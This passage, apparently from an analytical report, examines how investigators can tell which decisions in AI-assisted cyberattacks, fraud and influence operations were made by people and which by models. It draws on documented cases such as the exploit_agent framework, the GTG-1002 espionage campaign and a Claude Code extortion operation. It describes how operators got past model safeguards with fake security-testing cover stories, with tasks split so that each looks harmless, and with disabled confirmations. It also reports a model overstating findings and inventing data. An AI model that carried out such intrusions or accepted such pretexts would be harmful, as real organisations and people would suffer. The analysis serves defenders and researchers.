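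Code can show which decisions are left to a model. Google's May edition analyses PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model and receives the next tap or swipe in reply. The fixed part of its prompt contains rules for judging the screen, and a separate routine adds the goal. The code therefore shows that the model picks the individual taps and that the goal comes from elsewhere. The fixed prompt doesn't show what the goal was on a particular phone or who set it.

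Investigators can sometimes infer from code alone that a model wrote it. Google had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a flaw in a web administration tool, although it didn't believe the model was Gemini. The exploit script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but they don't show who chose the tool or who planned the mass attack in which the criminals meant to use the script.

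In the malware CANFAIL, the model wrote comments saying that certain blocks of code do nothing. Google thinks the operator probably asked the model for inert filler to disguise the rest of the code. If so, the comments are evidence that a person decided on the disguise.

Whoever finds the server, whether a security company, the police or a rival, holds this material. It shows the server at only one moment, and a file may describe a plan that nobody carried out.

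### Traces on victims' systems

Victims and the security firms they hire have network records, altered files and any programs the intruder left behind. From these they can work out what happened, in what order and how fast. The evidence can also show that the intruder was selective, for example by skipping payroll records and copying only supplier contracts, but it seldom shows whether a person or a model made that choice.

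Prompts normally stay on the attacker's side, except when malware uses the victim's own AI tools. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated one such program, QUIETVAULT. It ran prompts through an AI command-line tool in the victim's environment to help find and steal login tokens for two software-development services. If such a prompt survives and names the tokens, it shows that the attacker decided what to steal and left the search to the model.

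Investigators usually write up these traces by labelling each step using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that cyberattackers use. This discards what little the traces contain about decisions. Anthropic points out that the catalogue does not yet cover autonomous orchestration or real-time decisions to change course. The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do, but it differed in the way an AI agent coordinated them.

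A skilful attack also doesn't show that a skilled person planned it. In its September publication, Anthropic warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since one person with a model can now run a campaign that used to need a team.

### Court filings and operators' own accounts

Prosecutors can get chat transcripts from an AI company with a warrant, or from a phone or laptop that police have seized. These transcripts can be very good evidence of a defendant's aims, which technical records seldom capture. But a criminal complaint quotes only the passages that help the case, and the prosecutor usually needs to prove intent. The prosecutor therefore has more reason to quote a message in which the defendant names a target than one in which the model suggests a target, which is more useful to the defence.

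A reader who has only the complaint can learn that a person made a particular choice but can't calculate a delegation share, because nobody outside the case knows how many exchanges the prosecutor left out. A complete transcript entered as an exhibit is nearly as good as a provider log, though it covers only the accounts investigators found.

Operators also describe their own methods in forum posts, interviews, ransom notes and guilty pleas. Only they can say what they would have done if the model had recommended something else, but they often have a reason to lie. A defendant may hope that blaming the model will reduce the sentence. A seller of criminal tools gains by exaggerating the AI. For example, Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, ran on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed.

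Notes that operators write for themselves deserve more trust than statements meant for a judge or a customer. But they are usually short and rarely include reasons.

### Speed, schedules and unattended runs

When no prompts survive, investigators often rely on timing. A person needs at least several seconds to read an error message, think and type a new command, so an intruder's session that produces ten commands a second for an hour was automated. But ordinary scripts have worked at this speed for decades, so a high request rate does not by itself show that an AI model was involved.

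Request rates in provider logs have the same limit, even though a model is certainly involved. Google's May edition reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. A program almost certainly sent them. Someone had fixed the question in advance and the model judged each flaw, but the rate alone would not show that split.

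Timing is more informative when something goes wrong. If an attempt fails and a different, suitable one follows two seconds later, no person chose the second attempt at that moment. Either a model chose it or someone had scripted it in advance. If the second attempt also fits an oddity of that network that nobody could have foreseen, a script is unlikely, and the analyst can attribute a tactical or technical decision to the model with some confidence. This reasoning rarely works for strategic decisions, because most operators choose an aim and a victim before the rapid activity begins.

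A scheduled job that starts at three every morning can run with nobody awake, but a person or an agent chose that time earlier. The system may record which account created the job, but that doesn't establish which of them made the choice, because an agent can use an account as easily as its owner can.

Long unattended runs are ambiguous too. Eight hours without a prompt might mean that the operator was asleep, or was watching a dashboard and saw no need to step in. Pauses can be more revealing than activity. If an agent stops before each theft and continues only after a message from the operator, the operation had an approval point there. A victim's records would show the same pause, but a network fault or usage limit could also have caused it.

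### A credential theft in under six hours

*From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google's September edition, describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an intruder used one organisation's cloud infrastructure to steal thousands of login credentials belonging to others. The campaign took less than six hours. Even if the intruder stole only 2,000 credentials, that is an average of at least one every 11 seconds, which is very strong evidence of automation.

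*Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes how an intruder, whom Google suspects of financial motives, broke into cloud infrastructure and then built an attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Playbooks prepared in advance drove the scanning and the collection of credentials. The system fixed its own errors and switched network addresses without an operator.

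The base for the attack was therefore chosen before the agents started work. The playbooks are standing instructions, so anything they specified about what to look for was not the agents' decision during the run. The agents did decide how to repair each fault, a technical choice, and perhaps when to change addresses. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the model in agentic attacks generally as a participant rather than an adviser, making decisions at machine speed, and this description fits the repairs well.

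The difficult part is establishing who wrote the playbooks. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker used the chatbot, the prompt and the instructions to plan the campaign as well as to build and run it. If the chatbot drafted the playbooks and the attacker skimmed them, the attacker only approved most of the tactical decisions, whereas an attacker who wrote them from experience made most of those decisions personally. The attack would run at the same speed in either case, so its speed isn't evidence of who decided.

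This case probably left better evidence than most, because the intruder ran the system inside a victim's cloud, where Mandiant's investigators could look for it. Other targets would have seen only traffic from a legitimate organisation's addresses.

### The November case: exploits with no human in the loop

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, reported no known end-to-end AI attack in the wild in February 2026. According to Riley, Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets in September. Google announced on 16 November that it had seen one.

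The evidence in Google's November edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, came from a staging server that its owner had left exposed. Attackers use staging servers to keep their tools and stolen material. This one hosted a framework called exploit_agent, which Markovic describes as a set of agents connected to several leading commercial models and to other models running locally. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, drafted code to take advantage of it (an exploit), and ran it. Websites that had not yet installed the patch were vulnerable.

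*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports Google's explanation that working from patches might appeal to attackers because a patch narrows the search to a finite amount of code. Pointing a model at flaws that vendors have already fixed may therefore be more efficient than having it look for undiscovered ones.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server) and removing webshells that rival attackers had planted. A configuration file had comments in Russian. One described the keys for the AI models as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", and the file included an instruction to enter them "right here, not in the chat". Records of the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education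 websites.

Google claimed that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, makes the broader claim that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The evidence better supports Google's narrower wording. Discovery and exploitation come in the middle of an operation, after someone has chosen an aim and before anyone decides what to do with the stolen data.

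The recovered material supports different conclusions about different decisions.

| Decision | Class | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To break into websites through newly patched flaws | Strategic | A person chose or approved it |
| Which websites to attack | Strategic | Unknown |
| Whether to launch each exploit | Tactical | A rule in the code settled it in advance |
| What the flaw was and how to exploit it | Technical | The models decided |
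| What to do with the stolen data | Strategic | Unknown |

If the framework ran every exploit it drafted, the models did not decide whether to launch. The launch decision then scores 0, like the Russian espionage group's rule about rebuilding detected tools, even though "no human in the loop" seems to describe this decision best. It would score 1 only if a model could hold an exploit back on its own judgment.

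It is harder to tell who chose the targets. Popular web applications have users all over the world, so a framework that attacked every vulnerable site probably wouldn't produce a cluster of French victims. A person may have supplied a list of sites or limited the search to France, or a model may have received a vague instruction and picked French media itself. The cluster could also be an accident of which victims' data was on the server that day. Victim records don't show which explanation is right. A target list could help, particularly if an agent's transcript showed who had produced it.

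The stolen data has a similar weakness. It shows that the operator had real victims, but the operator could have carried out some of the thefts with the password-guessing scripts on the same server. Tying a particular theft to exploit_agent would require matching records, such as the same exploit in both the framework's files and the victim's logs.

The comment about the keys, "Right here, not in the chat", is the kind of note a coding assistant leaves to stop its user pasting a secret into the conversation. A model may therefore have written the configuration file, and perhaps much of the framework, in which case the launch rule could itself be a ratified decision. But one member of a group could also have written the comment for another, and one line is not enough to tell which. The word "pilot" suggests that the operator regarded the system as a trial.

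Google's findings date the first documented case to the quarter before mid-November 2026, but such attacks may have begun earlier. This one came to light because of an exposed server, and a more careful operator might have started sooner without being noticed. The two Google editions may also have applied slightly different standards. CyberInsider's account of the September edition limits the denial to zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's maker, while exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had patches. The steps from a patch to a working attack could now run unattended, but that doesn't show whether operators also began to delegate more strategic decisions. Google's May edition had suggested that automating research lets attackers concentrate their people on strategy.

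### Decisions that left no record

Each of the sources so far can miss the most important decisions, even if it is complete and genuine, because people also think, talk to accomplices and write on paper. For example, the operators of one influence campaign aimed at the Central African Republic did most of their planning offline. An analyst who has only the model's side of such a case will tend to overstate the model's share of the decisions, because people made most of the missing ones.

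In the extortion case, suppose the extortionist chose the aim, the victim and whether to publish the files without using a computer. The provider's logs would then contain only 17 of the 20 decisions. The model made 12 of those and the extortionist ratified another 3, so the equal-weight range calculated from the logs would be 71–88%, when the true range is 60–75%.

The analyst can avoid this by keeping the missing decisions on the list and treating each as an unknown value between 0 and 1. The range becomes 60–90%, which is wide but contains the right answer. The strategic share becomes 0–100%, because three of the four strategic decisions are missing and the extortionist ratified the fourth. This range shows readers that the logs provide almost no evidence about strategy.

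Missing records can also hide a model's influence. An operator might ask one company's model to choose a victim, a second company's to plan the break-in and a third's to write the code. Each company would see only part of the operation, and the third would see a customer who gives precise instructions and doesn't appear to need advice. The exploit_agent framework was connected to several models, so no single provider's logs could have contained all of its work.

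Anyone can download an open-weight model, and when misusers run one themselves, no AI company has logs of its use. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, is suspected of running one inside cloud systems it had broken into, where providers could not see it. Any records of the group's prompts would then be on the hacked machines, and an investigator would have to reach them before the group deleted them.

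The gaps are unlikely to be random. An operator who hides part of an operation will probably hide the most incriminating part, and choosing victims is more incriminating than debugging a script. An analyst therefore should not assume that the missing decisions resemble the recorded ones.

### How strong a claim each kind of evidence supports

The ratings below are rough judgments and assume the material is genuine. Two sources together can support more than either alone, such as when a command in an operator's transcript also appears in the victim's records.

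| Evidence | Automation carried out the step | A model chose the step | A model chose the aim, target or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full provider logs | Strong | Strong | Strong if the choice first appears in the model's output; weak if it arrives in a prompt |
| Agent transcripts saved by the operator | Strong | Strong | Moderate to strong, if the set is complete |
| Instruction files and code | Moderate; strong with proof that they ran | Moderate, for choices the instructions leave open | Weak, unless they explicitly leave the choice to the model |
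| Traces on victims' systems | Strong | Weak to moderate | Very weak |
| Request rates, scheduled jobs and unattended runs | Strong | Weak; moderate when the system adapts to something unforeseen | None |
| Passages quoted in court filings | Moderate | Moderate, for the quoted choice only | Moderate, for the quoted choice only |
| Operators' public statements | Weak | Weak | Weak, but sometimes the only evidence |

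## Two reported intrusions worked through

Anthropic has described two intrusions from 2025 in enough detail for an outsider to score some of the decisions in them. In one, a criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Both accounts are Anthropic's own summaries, so readers cannot check what the prompts contained.

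### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code against government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions within about a month. The criminal threatened to expose the data that Claude had copied, instead of locking victims' computers as ransomware gangs usually do.

The operator kept instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code consulted in every interaction. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods of attack, and a framework for prioritising targets. Anything specified there counts as the operator's choice. But Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to take, and how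 to word demands to frighten a particular victim. In a web summary of the case, Anthropic (2025) writes that Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions. If that is accurate, the operator delegated them and the model did not overstep its instructions.

It is harder to say who chose the victims. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and technology, and the operator used such scans to attack opportunistically. Organisations therefore became candidates because their equipment was vulnerable, but someone or something still had to choose which ones to pursue. The framework in CLAUDE.md may have largely determined those choices, but Anthropic doesn't say how specific the framework was or whether Claude helped draft it.

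Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. The amounts in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though the report says elsewhere that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The report also doesn't say whether the operator changed Claude's figures before sending them.

Claude also wrote "profit plans" that set out several ways to make money from a victim: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals whose records were in it. Because the plans offered a choice, the operator may have kept the formal decision about how to profit, even though Claude had produced all the options.

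The report includes a sample profit plan that ends with a recommendation, and a sample session summary showing that the operator had disabled confirmations. Anthropic labels both samples as simulated, so an analyst shouldn't score anything from them. Real versions would be valuable evidence. With confirmations disabled, for example, the agent could have run commands without approval for each one.

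### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group behind the operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, attacked technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

The group had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

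A person started each attack by specifying a target. Claude then explored the target's systems and looked for weaknesses largely on its own. People had to approve the move from exploring to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials (such as usernames and passwords) to reach further systems, and access to especially sensitive systems. They also made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. Between these approvals, Claude wrote and tested the code for the break-in, worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

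The targets' names came in prompts, which by itself is weak evidence that people chose them. But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, also testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) that the campaign's victims matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. A group working for a state probably gets its priorities from that state, so a score of 0 for the choice of targets seems safe.

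The published account is less clear about who chose the next step within an attack. In one passage, Claude is the "orchestration system" that breaks the attack into tasks for other instances of Claude. In the next, Claude is an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose logic tracks progress and moves the attack from phase to phase. The framework's code may have fixed the sequence, Claude may have worked it out as it went, or each may have determined some of the steps. An outside observer could not tell these possibilities apart.

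### What the 80 to 90 percent refers to

The best-known figure from the case is AI's share, 80 to 90 percent, but Anthropic and its staff have given several descriptions of what it is a share of.

| Source | What Claude did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report | "all tactical work" |
| Announcement on Anthropic's website | "the campaign" |
| Graham's spoken testimony | the work "that previously required humans to do" |
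| Graham's written testimony | "campaign tasks" |

The full report's wording is the narrowest, because tactical work excludes choosing the targets and presumably also building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system.

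Suppose the tactical work came to 100 units, of which Claude did 85, and people did another 50 units of work building the framework and choosing targets. Claude would have done 85% of the tactical work but only 57% of the campaign (85 of 150 units). These numbers are invented, and the real proportions could be quite different, but they show why quoting the tactical figure as a share of "the campaign" claims more than the full report does.

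The full report also estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". This figure appears to be 100 percent minus Claude's share of the tactical work, which would make it people's share of the tactical work, not of the total effort. Graham's written testimony describes the remaining 10 to 20 percent as tasks in which operators reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models. This suggests that both figures cover only the running of the attacks, not the preparation.

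Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it put out as text, and inferred that the model was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for someone to read. This is strong evidence of automation, but not of who chose each step. Anthropic also hasn't published how it calculated the percentage.

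One of the inputs, the request rate, was also wrong at first. The announcement Anthropic published with the report said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, but Technology Magazine (2026) still printed the original figure in January. The mistake exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds. It doesn't undermine the finding that the attacks were automated, because several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard.

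The announcement also gives a count of human decisions, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". This is closer to what a delegation share needs, because it counts choices rather than work. The total, though, depends on what counts as a campaign. The report's title refers to the entire operation as one campaign, but in the text, operators "began campaigns by inputting a target" and Claude kept a separate context for each active campaign. If each target was a separate campaign, 30 targets would give at most 120 to 180 critical decisions. The true number would be lower, since most of the attacks failed and many probably never reached the later approval points, but it would still be far higher than the four to six that a reader might assume for the whole operation.

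### How much of the time was Claude's

The full report works through two examples, with times for Claude and for the people supervising it. In one, Claude finds a flaw in a target's systems and exploits it. In the other, it extracts and sorts the contents of a database. Claude's share of the time is its own time divided by the total:

time share = model time ÷ (model time + human time)

The lowest possible share pairs Claude's shortest run with the longest human review, and the highest pairs its longest run with the shortest review.

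| Example | Claude | People | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 60 ÷ 70 = 85.7% | 240 ÷ 242 = 99.2% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 120 ÷ 140 = 85.7% | 360 ÷ 365 = 98.6% |

Both examples therefore give a range of about 86% to 99%. The ends of this range are unlikely, since a longer run usually produces more to review. Pairing short runs with short reviews and long runs with long ones gives shares of about 95% to 97%, above the 80% to 90% Anthropic reports. The company must have measured something other than time, or included parts of the operation in which people were busier.

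Another crude measure is to count the actions that the report lists. Claude took 14 in the flaw example and 9 in the database example, and the people took 2 in each. Claude's share is therefore 23 out of 27, or 85%, which is in the middle of Anthropic's range. The match is probably a coincidence, because the count depends on how finely the writer divided up Claude's work.

Neither measure captures much about judgment. In both examples, the human entries show someone reviewing Claude's findings and recommendations, then approving either exploitation of the flaw or the final choice of data to take. People controlled every approval point on the list, so an analyst who counted only approvals could report that Claude made none of those decisions.

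The time share can also change when the decisions stay the same. If Claude takes two hours to search a network and a person spends ten minutes deciding what to do with the results, Claude's share of the time is 92%. On a slower network, the same search takes four hours and the share rises to 96%, even though the person makes the same decision with the same care.

### Whether the approvals were real choices

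By the time an operator approved an attack, Claude had already found the flaw, tested it, written the report and recommended what to do. Claude had also sorted the stolen data by intelligence value before anyone reviewed it. If Claude's summary left out a database, the operator couldn't easily decide to take the data in it.

The short review times support the same conclusion. In the flaw example, all the human work took between two and ten minutes, including reading the findings. That is enough time for an experienced intruder to judge a report on a familiar kind of flaw, but not to check several hours of exploration independently.

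There is better evidence that the operators sometimes disagreed with Claude. Technology Magazine quotes what Klein told the Wall Street Journal about the operators' responses at the critical points. His examples include "Yes, continue", "Don't continue" and "that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Klein may have been paraphrasing. If the operators did refuse some proposals, they were not simply approving whatever Claude proposed.

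They had good reason to be suspicious. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the group therefore had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, and it regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham told Congress much the same, adding that the checking took up operators' time and limited the campaign's effectiveness.

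These false claims make blind approval less likely, but an operator who checks a result may still not think about what to do with it. For example, an operator might spend five minutes testing whether a password works, then give no thought to whether to use it to enter a government ministry's mail system.

Reviews of two to ten minutes also seem too short for careful validation of everything. The framework may have done some of the checking automatically, since it included tools for confirming that an exploit had worked. Or the operators may have checked only the results they meant to use. The times in the examples may also leave out some of the validation, in which case they understate the human share.

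Anthropic could probably narrow this down by checking its logs for how many of the false claims the operators noticed before going ahead. If there were about 100 approvals, even a count of the refusals would be informative. The company has published neither number.

It would also help to know why Claude stopped where it did. Graham wrote in his testimony that the models "still requested approval" before moving on. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent its list of a target's systems to a person and waited for the person to review it before going on to the next step. If the group built these stops into its framework, people had decided in advance which choices to keep for themselves. If Claude paused without being set up to, the model influenced which choices reached a person.

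The approvals are therefore ratified decisions, and most of them have to be scored as a range from 0 to 1. Klein's examples suggest that some should be scored 0, but they don't show which ones.

Anthropic's later descriptions seem to conflict with its original report about who made decisions about data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) credits the agent with real-time decisions about "what data to collect", whereas the original report gives people the final say over what to take. Both can be right if Claude decided what to gather and examine inside a victim's network and people decided what left it. The campaign's MITRE ATT&CK entry supports this reading, since it says the operators reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before removing it. But the entry relies almost entirely on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

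### Criticism of the November report

Security researchers objected to the report within days, mostly because it contained little that anyone could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an intruder. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public.

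The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports harsher reactions. An offensive security specialist known as djnn wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable" and that the report left out what tools the group had used and what it had stolen. Kostas T, a consultant, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

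LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives. The company benefits if people believe its models are powerful and its monitoring works. That is a reason to want outside confirmation, but not evidence that the percentage is wrong. The missing indicators are a serious problem for defenders, and publishing them would have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks happened. It would have helped little in testing the 80 to 90 percent figure, because an indicator such as a network address doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step.

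Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the criticism that matters most for measuring delegation. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. They also didn't know how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

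The 80 to 90 percent figure depends on how Anthropic counted the work done by standard tools. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar programs, which Claude operated. Attackers were automating scans long before language models existed. If Anthropic credited Claude with all the work those programs did, the figure includes work that attackers could already automate. Graham's claim is stronger than the report's because it covers only work that previously required humans, and Anthropic hasn't published the evidence for it.

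Klein's interview with CyberScoop answers some of Easterly's questions in general terms. Klein confirmed that people reviewed results between steps and said this was why Anthropic hadn't called the operation fully automatic. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in the report's diagram at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work, which fits the estimate of four to six decision points. But the diagram and the estimate both come from Anthropic, so their agreement shows only that the company was consistent.

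Other critics doubted the story itself. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-sponsored group would choose a closely monitored American service over a private model, and suggested that the group might have wanted to be seen. If so, the heavy automation could have been partly a demonstration, and the campaign would be a poor guide to how such groups work when they try to stay hidden. Saade offered no direct evidence for this, and a simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. Graham told Congress that the group had used an American model because it was the state of the art.

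### More automation in one case, more delegated strategy in the other

Between them, the two published accounts describe nine decisions in enough detail to score. In the table, 0 means the person made the decision, 1 means the model did, and 0–1 means the decision was ratified or the account doesn't make clear who made it.

| Decision | Class | Extortion case | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
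| The aim | Strategic | 0 | 0 |
| Which organisations to attack | Strategic | 0–1 | 0 |
| How to profit from the data | Strategic | 0–1 | Not applicable |
| How much to demand | Strategic | 0–1 | Not applicable |
| What to threaten, and how to word it | Strategic | 1 | Not applicable |
| When to move from exploring to breaking in | Tactical | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| How to find a way through the network | Tactical | 1 | 1 |
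| Whether to use stolen credentials | Tactical | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Which data to take | Tactical | 1 | 0–1 |

With equal weights, the model's share of the strategic decisions is 20–80% in the extortion case (one to four of five) and 0% in the espionage campaign (none of two). Its share of the tactical decisions is 50–100% in the extortion case and 25–100% in the espionage campaign. The tactical ranges overlap too much to show which operator delegated more. The strategic shares suggest that the extortionist did, although the espionage campaign is better known for its autonomy.

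That conclusion depends on a few debatable scores. The purpose of espionage is to obtain data, so the choice of data is arguably part of the aim. If it counts as strategic in both cases, the strategic shares become 33–83% and 0–33%, and the ranges meet at 33%. The score of 1 for the threats also relies on one sentence in which Anthropic says Claude decided how to craft them. If the extortionist read and approved every note before sending it, that score becomes 0–1 too, and the original strategic range widens to 0–80%.

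Anthropic's own comparison seems to suggest the opposite, that more judgment was delegated to AI in the espionage campaign than in the extortion case. The November report calls the espionage campaign an escalation and says that in the earlier extortion case people remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Yet the August report says that AI made strategic and tactical decisions in that case about targeting, exploitation and monetisation.

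The two statements can both be true, because being in the loop is different from making the decisions. An extortionist who spends all day asking Claude what to steal, what to threaten and how much to demand is constantly involved but may decide very little. A spy who enters one target in the morning and returns twice to approve the next phase is rarely involved, but has chosen the victim and kept the power to stop the attack. Anthropic mainly compared how often people stepped in.

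Even the difference in automation is less certain than it looks. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein telling The Verge that in the extortion case Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". If so, Claude did most of the work there too, and the espionage group's main advance was a framework that needed fewer prompts and attacked several targets at once. Anthropic gives no percentage for the extortion case to compare with the 80 to 90 percent in the espionage case.

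The difference in strategy may have more to do with the operators than with the technology. A state-sponsored group has superiors who want particular information from particular places, so it can't leave the choice of victim to a model. A criminal looking for money can accept almost any victim and any workable threat, so loses little by letting the model choose.

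## Influence operations, fraud and planned violence

Many of the decisions an analyst scores in an intrusion, such as which route to take through a network and which files to steal, have no counterpart in a propaganda campaign or a shooting. Those crimes also involve strategic, tactical and technical decisions, but the analyst has to draw up a new list of them for each type of crime.

| | Strategic | Tactical | Technical |
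|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence operation** | Whom to promote or attack, and which audience to reach | Which story to run or post to answer, when, and under which persona | Wording, translation, images |
| **Fraud** | Whom to defraud, with what false story, and for how much | What to tell a victim next, and when to ask for money | Wording, fake photos, payment pages |
| **Planned violence** | Whether to attack, whom and where | When to attack | How to carry it out |

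Influence operations and frauds consist largely of messages, which a model can write and send by itself. But in a shooting, a person carries out the act, so a model can take over judgment only by giving advice that the person follows.

### A radio station in the Central African Republic

In one of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. Anthropic believes the operator was the local media coordinator for Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which probably came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023.

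The operator supplied the topics and the talking points, which favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts, graphics and briefings, including some for the president's spokesperson. On the operator's instructions, it avoided formatting that makes text look machine-written, so that the output would pass as a local journalist's work. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic rated the operation's reach Category Four on a six-category scale.

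Claude also handled personnel work. It wrote job descriptions, a scoring rubric for staff, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operation scored staff articles against the rubric, and the operator asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude pointed out that the rubric gave weight to politics, the operator relabelled that part in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

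The operator also kept updated files on opposition politicians, drafted statements for spokespeople at the Russian House, a cultural centre, and forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused the most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator then switched to a version that cited anonymous sources.

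| Decision | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to promote and whom to attack | Strategic | 0 |
| Which audience and outlets to use | Strategic | 0 |
| Whether to accuse named people of being militants | Strategic | 0 |
| Topics and talking points for each item | Tactical | 0 |
| Whether political loyalty counts in scoring staff | Tactical | 0 |
| Which staff to keep or dismiss | Tactical | 0–1 |
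| How to present the accusations after the refusal | Tactical | 0 |
| Whether to hide signs of AI writing | Technical | 0 |
| How to word the scripts, posts and contracts | Technical | 1 |

Claude made none of the three strategic decisions and at most one of the four tactical ones. Anthropic describes too few technical choices to calculate a meaningful share, but Claude evidently made most of them.

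The scores of zero for delegating strategy are unusually well supported here. Anthropic infers from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning happened offline. An operator could in principle have used a different model for that planning, but Wagner was running the station years before any chatbot could have suggested its political line.

The staffing decision is harder to score because Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator followed Claude's recommendations or whether anyone lost a job. If three strikes led automatically to dismissal under the rule Claude had drafted, the judgment lay mostly in scoring the articles, and it is unclear from the account whether a person or Claude did that. If the operator instead asked Claude for an opinion on each employee and acted on it, Claude in effect decided who would write the station's news. The decision counts as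 tactical because the staff were not the operation's target, but its effects could last longer than those of any one broadcast.

There is much less doubt about who decided the political weighting. The operator kept it after Claude raised a concern, which is very good evidence that a person made the decision.

Claude's refusal changed what happened, but it doesn't raise the delegation share, because the operator had already decided to accuse real people. The refusal belongs on the separate list of things a model did outside its instructions. Anthropic credits the operator with the switch to anonymous sources, but models often suggest a milder alternative when they refuse. If Claude did so here, the operator only approved the idea, and the tactical range would be 0–50%.

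### A network in which the model chose when to engage

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier operation whose operator delegated more. The operation was a commercial service that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator had Claude decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. Claude also wrote the comments, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the images.

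The aim, and presumably the audience, came from the clients' political narratives. Both score 0 because a person made these decisions, though it may have been the client rather than the operator. Creating the personas scores 0–1 because it is less clear who did it. Anthropic says in one place that the operator created them, each with its own political alignment, and in another that the operation used Claude to create and maintain them.

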